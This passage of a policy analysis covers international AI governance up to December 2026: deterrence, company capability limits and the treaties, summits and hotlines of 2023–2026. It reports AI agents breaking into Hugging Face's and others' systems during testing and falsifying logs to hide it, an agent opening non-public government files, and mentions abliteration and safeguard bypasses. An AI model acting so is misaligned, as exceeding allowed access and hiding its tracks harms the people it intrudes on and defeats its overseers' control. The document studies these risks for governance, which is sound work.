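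Making the threat believable is harder. The state that has held back expects −20 if it does nothing. Suppose a successful attack restores the 50 it had before and a failed one leaves it at −20. With a 29 percent chance of success, it expects about 0 from attacking and 25 from joining the race. It would prefer attacking to racing only if the attack had a better than 64 percent chance of success, even if attacking carried no risk of war. It could both attack and race, but then deterrence would have failed to prevent the race.

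Critics doubt that governments could tell when to act. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence and find it much less reliable. A missile attack is unmistakable, whereas a bid for superintelligence might look like another commercial training run, and satellite photographs would not show better algorithms. If AI systems do most of the research themselves, the decisive step could take place in a data centre with no visible increase in activity. A government that waited for proof could miss it, and one that acted on suspicion might bomb a company doing nothing unusual. Sabotage might also delay a developer by only a few months if it had copied the model elsewhere.

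Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND worried that threats of this kind could make the competition less stable. A government whose data centre had been bombed would be under great pressure to retaliate, and the attacker could not be sure that the retaliation would be limited to data centres. Developers who expected sabotage would also scatter their chips and hide their work, so rivals would see less than they do now.

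Nuclear deterrence supports MAIM less than its name suggests. Mutual assured destruction deterred both sides from using weapons they already had, because neither could escape retaliation. MAIM would have to stop a state from acquiring something, so a closer precedent is an attack on a nuclear programme before it produces a bomb. Great powers have considered such attacks on one another but held back. The United States did not attack the Soviet programme in the 1940s or the Chinese one in the early 1960s, and both countries got the bomb.

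States have attacked the nuclear programmes of weaker opponents, with mixed results. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq put far more money and staff into the secret enrichment work that inspectors later failed to find. The Stuxnet computer worm, generally attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2009, but Iran replaced them within a year or so. These cases support the claim that states will sabotage a programme they fear, but they do not show that the threat of sabotage makes a determined government stop. The long restraint between nuclear powers also suggests that fear of war would hold back a state considering sabotage as well as one racing ahead.

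Letting rivals see enough for deterrence to work would require much of what a treaty would need, including declared data centres, some inspection and agreement on what counts as a forbidden bid. Deterrence may be easier to start than a treaty because nobody has to sign it, but governments would still have to talk to make it safe.

### Preparing for a window

Leicht objects to designing international rules before governments want them, not to such rules in principle. Leicht separates preventive institutions, set up before powerful AI arrives, from agreements that respond to something AI has already done, and thinks only the second kind has much chance.

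Part of the argument is about national interests. The United States can change how its companies build AI through its own laws, and most of what it wants from other governments has nothing to do with AI. Other countries know less about the technology and have little to bargain with, and the great powers may read their proposals as an attempt to catch up. Verification would be politically difficult for the United States and China because each would have to show outsiders its most closely guarded models, and China might also have to reveal how many smuggled chips it uses.

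Timing matters because governments will change their minds about what they want as they learn more about AI, and a bargain that suited them a year earlier will then collapse. When the United States sorted countries into tiers for chip exports, governments such as India's made surprisingly little effort to get into a better tier. Leicht takes this as a sign that their foreign ministries had not grasped how much the chips could matter. The European Union's AI Act nearly collapsed after a similar change. Officials had drafted it as a fairly technical law on product safety, and when AI became a major political subject, ministers and heads of government reopened compromises they had not made themselves.

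Leicht therefore advises experts to prepare short, separate proposals that leaders could adopt in an emergency, and to brief the governments most likely to host or mediate the talks. The emergency could be an engineered disease, a destructive cyberattack, an arms race that has become too expensive or a powerful system in the hands of a reckless state.

The Washington Naval Treaty supports the central claim, since the main powers signed it when they no longer wanted to pay for the naval arms race. It also supports the advice on preparation, because Hughes opened the conference with a list of ships to scrap and the other delegations had to respond to it.

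Leicht's most useful model is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, a narrow agreement on one danger from one country, but it fits the argument less well. Negotiators could work quickly and keep the deal narrow because much of what they needed already existed. Iran had been bound by the Non-Proliferation Treaty for decades, the IAEA had trained inspectors, and the Additional Protocol set out what they could ask to see. Without them, the diplomats would have had to invent an inspection system during a crisis. Leicht acknowledges that the deal did not last; the United States left it in 2018.

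Leicht cites the Treaty of Versailles as a warning about agreements made in a hurry by leaders who push the experts aside. The League of Nations' Covenant, with its unanimity rule and vague guarantees, was drafted in the same few months. But a few preventive treaties have held, which counts against Leicht's argument. States banned nuclear weapons from orbit in 1967 before anyone had stationed one there, and most members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty joined without ever having had a weapons programme. Even these treaties came after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had frightened both superpowers and created an opening for agreement.

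Leicht had expected the chance of a wake-up call to shrink as policymakers got used to progress in AI, but in 2026 the attack on Hugging Face helped convince the head of a leading company that the industry must slow down. That month, Leicht and Singer wrote in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (2026) that companies would first have to agree on what a slower pace meant and how to check it, and that governments would have to remove legal obstacles, bind any company that held out and extend the approach to other countries. Governments had moved less towards a slowdown. President Trump had shown no interest and Beijing had refused, though Singer thought China's position might change as its companies saw dangerous behaviour in their own models.

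A strategy of waiting has two weaknesses. First, the crisis that makes governments willing to agree could be the catastrophe itself, or come too shortly before it. Second, leaders can sign a text overnight, but developing tested monitoring devices and a register of chips takes longer. Harack and colleagues allowed five years for such work. If governments want to use a crisis, they have to start on the equipment while most of them still see no reason to. This is a large exception to Leicht's advice, although it applies to tools and not institutions.

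### Limits agreed among companies

Companies can move faster than governments, and in November 2026 OpenAI proposed that they do so. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers agree on limits to their models' capability and commit not to cross them until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (Do Rosario, 2026) reports his warning that AI could speed up its own development as soon as 2027. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed limits on how far superintelligence should surpass people. These limits could rise as safety techniques improved and people became more capable.

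OpenAI would measure capability partly by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. The text is divided into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the model gives each possible next token a probability. If the tokens that actually follow had the probabilities *q*₁, *q*₂ and so on up to *q*ₙ, then

perplexity = exp[−(ln *q*₁ + ln *q*₂ + … + ln *q*ₙ) ÷ *n*]

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing blindly among four options. If the probability were one half, the perplexity would be 2, and a lower perplexity means better prediction. Perplexity is an attractive measure for a limit because a developer can calculate it during training, before anyone uses the model, and because it reflects what the model can do more closely than a count of arithmetic operations does.

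Perplexity would be a difficult basis for an agreement. Companies divide text differently and test on different material, so they would need a common test that none of them had trained on. Perplexity misses the improvement a model gets from reasoning step by step, as Pachocki admits. Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's published figures, because the figures come from its own code. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* sets out these problems. A company could stay under the limit and put its effort into reasoning, as the navies put theirs into cruisers.

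Altman and Brockman argue that shared standards would keep careful companies from falling behind. When OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September for safety work, it lost time to competitors and could not tell whether they were being as careful. This is the trust problem in the game, and it may be easier to solve among a handful of companies that employ many of the same people than between governments. Under an earlier scheme, *Coordinated Pausing*, developers would stop together once one of them had discovered a dangerous model. OpenAI's version would set the limits before that happened.

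The proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would verify it or what would happen to a company that crossed it. A company that thought the risk was low would therefore have the same reason to race as an optimistic state. According to Leicht and Singer, some people argue that the president may be able to use competition law to stop companies from coordinating. An agreement among American developers would also not include Chinese ones unless someone invited them.

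Amodei wants the law to require most of this. The sequel proposes that Congress require risk assessments, outside tests and embedded evaluators, and let the government block a model that becomes too capable for its safeguards. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait and has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The gap between 14 days and 60 suggests how much longer a company thinks it could wait if its competitors had to wait too.

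Anthropic and OpenAI both promised embedded evaluators, but thezvi reports that the companies are not showing them everything an employee would see, because they have trade secrets to protect. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security evidently applies even between a company and evaluators it has invited, so a foreign inspector can expect much less access.

OpenAI's argument about competition has a precedent in DuPont, which supported international limits on CFCs once it had substitutes to sell. That case supports Amodei's version over OpenAI's, because DuPont wanted governments to bind its competitors and did not rely on the competitors' promises. The best precedent for voluntary restraint is from biology. In 1974 a group of leading scientists asked colleagues to postpone some experiments that combined the genes of different organisms. Researchers largely complied, and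 after a conference at Asilomar in California in 1975 they resumed the work under safety rules. But most of them worked at universities, had little money at stake and depended on public grants, which the US government soon made conditional on following the rules. Companies that have raised billions to build the next AI model have far more money at stake.

### Shared terms before red lines

Liu Chong, of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), argues that governments should agree on shared terms for the risks of AI before they try to set red lines. CICIR is affiliated with China's Ministry of State Security, and in 2025 its technology researchers described American policy as the "containment" of Chinese AI, as Bishop notes in *Anger over Ascend guidance and "AI containment"* (2025). Starting with shared terms would let the American and Chinese governments discuss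 the risks without first settling their dispute over chips.

There is a good argument for agreeing on shared definitions. If American officials use "loss of control" for a system that resists being switched off, and Chinese officials use it for one that spreads forbidden information, they could sign the same red line and each accuse the other of crossing it. They also couldn't compare their estimates of the risk, and in the game a difference between 10 and 25 percent is enough to start a race. The League of Nations offers some support. Article 16 of its Covenant applied to a member that had "resorted to war", and the absence of a declared war over Manchuria helped governments avoid acting. Clearer wording would have removed that excuse, but probably not their reluctance to act.

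Other cases suggest that agreeing on vocabulary is not enough. In the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, the two sides could not agree on what "strategic" meant. The Soviets wanted it to cover any weapon that could reach the other side's territory, including American aircraft in Europe. The negotiators set the question aside and limited the launchers that both sides could count. In 2015 the five recognised nuclear-weapon states published a glossary of more than 200 nuclear terms, prepared under China's leadership. No limit on their weapons followed, and China has since greatly expanded its arsenal.

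Bishop's *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal*, an American proposal for a permanent dialogue, also includes shared terminology and measurement, which the two countries would develop alongside practical measures such as warning each other of AI incidents. That approach seems better suited to a technology that may change a great deal during a year of meetings. Officials would have to define a few terms to decide which incidents to report, and the first reports would show whether both sides understood those terms in the same way.

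## What governments have agreed on AI, 2023 to December 2026

By early December 2026, governments had signed more than half a dozen international texts on advanced AI. Only one is a treaty, and it concerns human rights. None limits how capable a model may become or how much compute a developer may use. Much of the diplomacy took place in the autumn of 2026, after AI agents broke into computer systems their developers never meant them to reach.

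### From Bletchley to the United Nations

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, whether deliberate or not, Computer Weekly reported. The next day, ten countries and the EU agreed with leading companies that government agencies would test new models before and after release. China, which had signed the declaration, is not among the ten countries that Out-Law News lists.

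At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from regions including the United States, China, Europe and the Middle East signed safety commitments. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, leading developers would publish frameworks for measuring the risks of their frontier models.

The only treaty on AI comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. The United States, Britain and the EU were among the first to sign it, in September 2024. Parties must ensure that public authorities use AI consistently with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also address the risks from private companies, but each party can choose how. The convention does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to their national security work. It needed five ratifications to enter into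 force, at least three of them from Council members. The United States signed the treaty but is not bound by it unless it also ratifies.

In February 2025, about sixty governments, including China's, endorsed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI at a summit in Paris. The United States and Britain refused for nearly opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry, while the British government said the statement lacked practical detail and did not address national security enough.

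That August, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel resembles the commission of experts that Lewis Ho and colleagues proposed in 2023. The Dialogue first met in July 2026. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), Secretary-General António Guterres said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in a discussion on AI. Neither the panel nor the Dialogue can require a government or company to do anything.

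### Agents outside their test environments

In July 2026, during a security evaluation, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They falsified logs to try to hide the break-in, according to VOA. In September the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had opened non-public files on a government portal for health-insurance statistics. A government review found that the agent had not reached sensitive personal data. Anthropic reported that a configuration error had given its systems internet access, and that they had then entered other organisations' computers.

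Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* points out that all this happened during testing, before any of the systems reached customers. The UN panel called the Hugging Face attack "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet" of how people could lose control of AI.

These incidents did far less damage than the disasters that led to earlier treaties. But they gave diplomats a concrete case of software from an American company entering another government's computers without any person ordering it to.

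### The Call for Control

On 21 September the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, published a one-page appeal during the UN General Assembly's annual meeting. The official text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), asks companies to develop safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. It also asks governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when models cross certain capability thresholds.

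Press counts of the signatories differ. The official page of 21 September lists 22 people, two of them Finnish, who represent 20 states and the European Commission. The states on that list include Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, but not the United States, China, Britain or France. By 20 November the total had reached 32 states and the Commission, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

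Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the appeal creates no agency, names no thresholds and binds nobody. Some newspapers overstated it as a demand for binding oversight. Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA. The IAEA can inspect a reactor because the state that owns it has accepted safeguards. The signatories of the appeal have not agreed to admit inspectors, and few of them have a frontier developer to inspect.

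Matthias Spielkamp, director of the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, objected that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He thinks governments have lost control of the companies rather than the technology, and could regain it by enforcing existing European law and the laws against hacking, with prison sentences or fines in the billions. His timetable is realistic, since climate negotiators needed five years to get from a framework convention to binding limits. But the companies are mostly American, and European courts would struggle to imprison their executives without American help.

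### One dialogue with two names

Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week and agreed to set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The two governments' accounts, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical except for the name of the technology. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, and said the leaders had agreed on that term. The Chinese State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

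The agreement was part of a larger package. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) lists the other items, including better tariff treatment for $30 billion of goods in each direction and Chinese purchases of American coal. This may help the dialogue survive, because a side that quit would also put the trade deals at risk. It also means that a trade dispute could disrupt the channel.

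The leaders described their aims differently. Xi said that AI must always remain under human control. Trump said before the summit that he and China both wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). It was unclear which incidents would count and what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

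Trump and Xi met again at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November. Beforehand, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, as The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports. Trump was vaguer afterwards, saying it was positive to have safeguards "at least on a minimal basis". Liu Chong had advised agreeing on terms first, but when a reporter asked Trump what the safeguards would be, he replied that he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz.

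In his speech to the summit, Trump said that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI and would not let it happen. He added that AI had some bad elements and needed careful management. Xi called for regional solidarity and openness, but the remarks that Interfax-Ukraine quotes do not mention AI. Xi's public position on AI therefore rests mainly on what he said in Washington. Neither leader offered to limit his own country's developers.

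### Singapore's framework convention

On 26 September Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly that states should explore a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards. Garekar (2026) reports in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* that Balakrishnan thought it was too late to call for a halt, given the rivalry between the great powers and the money at stake. He wanted rigorous testing before release, limits on what autonomous systems may do and ways to intervene when they misbehave. He named the International Telecommunication Union, which sets technical standards, and the IAEA as models.

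Balakrishnan acknowledged that countries do not trust one another, and proposed starting with comparable tests and cross-border reporting of incidents. A framework convention would suit that gradual approach. By 23 November, 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed a declaration urging the General Assembly to open negotiations, according to Biometric Update.

A majority of UN members could start and even finish such a negotiation without the United States or China, as they did with the treaty banning nuclear weapons, which 122 states voted to adopt in July 2017. That treaty entered into force in 2021, but no nuclear-armed state has joined, and it has not reduced the number of warheads. An AI convention adopted this way might still be useful for reporting incidents and training inspectors, but it would not restrain the companies that build frontier models unless their governments joined.

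### Promises by companies

On 29 September Trump signed a voluntary accord at the White House with the heads of six American companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI company, which is now part of SpaceX. The accord concerns how the companies control their own models. Officials met the companies on 3 December to set dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company is to do three things by 31 December: form an internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process to ensure that models do not enter other systems unexpectedly. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum standards for those controls, and an independent committee of its board will "aim to" review compliance.

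These are the most specific deadlines in any of the autumn's texts. But each company will choose and pay its own auditor, and no foreign government has a right to see the audit results.

President Emmanuel Macron of France organised the Paris Call of 9 November, which governments and companies signed. The full text is in the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The signatories promise to work on a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish the non-sensitive findings in a standard format. Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to build ways to shut a model down, even during training and internal use. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers.

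Much of the wording makes it easy to back out. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices. The signatories will explore whether a mechanism for cooperating on incidents would help. For models whose weights anyone can download, they only acknowledge the danger of abliteration, which is editing a model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests.

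The Dutch list of 10 November names nine states: Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. It also names nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and Hugging Face. More joined later, and by 23 November Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent took part in the meeting but that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacked enforcement power.

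### Bridgetown and after

The UN and Barbados held a summit in Bridgetown on 23 November, mainly about countries that use AI without building it. The organisers planned no negotiated outcome and excluded military uses. Guterres asked governments to begin discussing a common framework for managing AI risks, with shared approaches to testing, independent evaluation and help for countries that could not otherwise apply it. His envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, had already said that the framework would be something each country could use to build its own safety institutions, not a treaty or regulation. He said that high-income countries have 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents, compared with six in low-income countries.

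On 1 December ministers meeting in Brussels called for a global agreement on AI safety. Hungary's technology minister wanted the EU to initiate it, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*. The General Assembly has scheduled an informal meeting on responsible AI for 15 December, and the next Global Dialogue is due in May 2027.

### Signed, bound and checked

A government that signs a declaration makes a political promise that it can break without breaking the law. Three days after the Paris Call, two of its signatories, the United Kingdom and Norway, agreed to cooperate on testing and on military AI. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states that it creates no rights or obligations under international or domestic law. A treaty in force binds the states that have ratified it, but it does not necessarily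 let anyone check whether they comply.

| Text | Who is in | What others can check | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | states that ratify it, and the EU if it does | reports to a conference of the parties | talks between the parties |
| Call for Control | 32 states and the European Commission | nothing yet | nothing |
| US–China dialogue and channel | two governments | whatever each chooses to tell the other | nothing announced |
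| Singapore's proposed convention | nobody yet | for negotiators to decide | for negotiators to decide |
| White House accord | six American companies | work of auditors whom the companies hire | no legal penalty |
| Paris Call | 18 states and 11 AI leaders, by Macron's count | published test results and some outside evaluation | nothing in the text, though national laws may apply |
| UN risk framework | nobody yet | independent evaluation, if states adopt it | no international penalty, since it would not be a treaty |

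An agreement's legal force does not determine whether anyone checks compliance. The Biological Weapons Convention binds its members but has no inspectors, whereas the White House accord is not binding but provides for auditors. Promises that are neither binding nor checked can still matter. In the autumn of 1991, Presidents George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev each announced that they would withdraw most of their short-range nuclear weapons. They signed no treaty and arranged no inspections, but thousands of warheads left service because both governments wanted to be rid of them as the Soviet Union fell apart. The United States later accused Russia of not fully keeping its promises, but had no agreed way to prove it.

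By the test of Downs and colleagues, most of the 2026 texts require little that the signatories were not already doing. Before the Paris Call, OpenAI and Anthropic had already promised to admit outside evaluators. The most likely exception is the Call's promise of a working shutdown mechanism during internal use, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in a test. Outsiders cannot yet confirm that a company has installed such a mechanism.

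### What a channel between two capitals does for everyone else

A channel between Washington and Beijing would connect the governments that oversee nearly all frontier developers. If an American AI agent entered a Chinese hospital's computers, the two governments could talk before either treated it as an attack. But the channel would not include Australia, whose government publicly confirmed an intrusion in September.

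Smaller states also worry that the two powers will settle matters between themselves and see no need for wider rules. Balakrishnan told the General Assembly that a lasting approach must give every state a meaningful stake, including those without the most advanced models. At Bridgetown the Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that small states often had no chance to contribute to rules that affected them. She agreed with an interviewer that a developer should pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency. She argued that the switch should be a condition of the sale.

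Her switch would protect Barbados from a faulty system that it had bought, but not from an agent attacking from abroad. Barbados also cannot easily insist on the switch without other countries joining it, because a developer would lose little by leaving such a small market.

The United States can already cut off foreign users of American AI models. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models after reports that someone had bypassed the models' safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both for everyone for 18 days. A foreign government that relied on the models would have had no say in the decision.

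Some great-power deals have led to wider agreements. In 1967 the American and Soviet governments submitted identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and other states then won changes, including the promise to negotiate on disarmament. In November 2014 Barack Obama and Xi announced climate targets together, which made it easier for almost every state to accept the Paris Agreement a year later. The partial test ban of 1963 is a less encouraging example. Three governments negotiated it and more than a hundred others joined, but the public lost much of its interest in a complete ban once radioactive fallout had diminished, and governments didn't agree on one until 1996.

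In 1967 and 2014 the two leading powers wanted other states to join them. Trump, by contrast, has said that he will prevent global regulation of AI, and he would probably say the same without the channel. The channel has not stopped other governments so far, since 12 more states signed the Call for Control in the two months after its launch. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September agreement may already be close to the most that the two countries can manage. If he is right, wider rules would not get in the way of a more ambitious agreement between them, so other states lose little by pressing for such rules.

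The United States does join groups whose purpose it supports. In June the State Department published a declaration from Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure the supply of chips and minerals. In the declaration, nearly three dozen countries favored pro-growth policies over strict AI regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). In mid-November the United States and eight partners agreed to protect AI technologies and supply networks from risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), which cites the Financial Times.

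Some middle powers belong to both camps. The Norwegian government's *Norway Joins the Pax Silica Initiative* presents membership as a gain for Norway's economy and security, and Norway also wrote the Call for Control with Finland. Belonging to both could give Norway a hearing in Washington, but Norway would also have something to lose if it pressed for rules the Americans opposed.

### A hotline or a duty to report

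Some people compare the new channel with the Cold War "red telephone", the link that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. During the Cuban missile crisis the year before, one of Khrushchev's letters had taken about twelve hours to reach President Kennedy. The link used teleprinters so that leaders could consider a written message before replying.

The line's first serious test was the Middle East war of June 1967, when Washington and Moscow exchanged about twenty messages. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, President Lyndon Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that the aircraft he was sending were going to help the ship. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, sees a similar need today. If AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, he writes, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that it was not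 attacking deliberately.

A hotline works only if the other side answers. After an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001, American officials spent hours trying to reach anyone in authority in Beijing. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. The United States and Russia agreed in 2013 to use a similar link for cyber incidents, and in 2016 the Obama administration used it to warn Russia against interfering in the American election. Russia denied interfering, and the link gave neither side a way to settle the facts.

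Johnson also knew whose aircraft they were. By contrast, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face on 11–13 July, but the company did not work out until 20 July that they were probably its own, according to its report on the attack. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack four days earlier. If the target had been Chinese, an American president on a hotline that week could have honestly denied any knowledge of the attack, but the denial would have misled China.

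The International Health Regulations deal better with that kind of uncertainty. States rewrote them in 2005, after China had been slow to report the respiratory disease SARS, and they bind 196 parties. A state must assess a suspicious outbreak within 48 hours. Officials ask whether it is serious, is unusual, could spread abroad, or might lead other states to restrict travel or trade. If any two are true, the state must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours. The WHO can also act on press reports or tips from doctors and ask the government to confirm them. A similar test would have required a state to report the Hugging Face attack, because it was unusual and could have spread to computers in other countries.

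The International Health Regulations set no penalty for failing to report an outbreak, and states have reason to fear the consequences of reporting one. At the end of 2019 the WHO learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan from public sources and had to ask China for details. In November 2021 South Africa promptly reported the coronavirus variant later named Omicron, and many governments banned flights from southern Africa within days. A country that reported a dangerous AI agent could similarly find its companies' services blocked abroad. The United States also left the WHO in January 2026, so the American government may not welcome AI rules modeled on the WHO's.

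The Soviet Union said nothing publicly about the Chernobyl accident in April 1986 until Sweden had detected the radiation. Five months later, states adopted a convention that requires a government to notify any country its nuclear accident could affect, either directly or through the IAEA. Both superpowers signed it at once. Notification is a much smaller demand than inspection, and a government gains little by hiding an accident it expects others to detect anyway. An AI agent may leave no trace that other countries can detect as they can radiation, so a comparable rule for AI would depend more on victims' reports.

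Experts quoted by VOA describe a system closer to the health regulations than to a telephone line. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then need a common threshold for reporting and technical staff to handle the notices. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution would have incidents that touch nuclear command systems go quickly to the leaders themselves. Governments can therefore combine the two models, using a leaders' line for the rare event that looks like an attack and routine notices for the rest. The routine notices would be easier to open to other countries, because a notice about a faulty agent is as useful to Australia as to China.

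### Macron's condition

In a video message to the Bridgetown summit, Macron argued that companies should have to agree to the Paris principles to enter markets. This was the only proposal by a leader that autumn to attach a penalty to an international text on AI. Like Montreal's trade limits, it would use access to members' markets to bring in outsiders, and it would put pressure on Google and Meta, which both do business in Europe.

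If accepting the principles meant only signing them, the condition would be easy to meet and would change little. The principles are broad enough that Google could probably sign without altering a model. To have more effect, members would have to require compliance, and somebody would have to decide what "appropriate" evaluation is and whether a company had allowed it. The EU already has some of the necessary powers. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can fine the developers of general-purpose models and restrict or withdraw a model from the market. Macron's idea would add most if Japan, Britain and Canada applied the same rules, because a company would then face one set of tests and lose more by failing them.

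The size of members' markets limits what they can demand. A developer that earned a fifth of its profits in member countries would give up those sales rather than accept a rule that cost it more than a fifth of its profits. Members could probably obtain tests, disclosure and prompt incident reports in return for market access, but they could not expect a developer to stop training its next model if it thought its future depended on that model.

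Carrying out the threat would also hurt members. Their businesses would lose access to some of the best models, and the United States might respond with tariffs, which Trump has threatened against countries whose digital rules he considers unfair to American companies. A ban that covered only new models and gave users time to switch would be more believable than one that cut off a service hospitals already relied on.

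Controlling market access also gives governments more power over what a company sells than over what it does before release. The agents that escaped in 2026 did so during testing, when there was no product to exclude. Members could partly address this by making sales depend on how a developer runs its models internally, which the Paris Call's promise on shutdown mechanisms already covers. To enforce that condition, they would need inspectors or trusted auditors in American laboratories, which would require the US government's permission.
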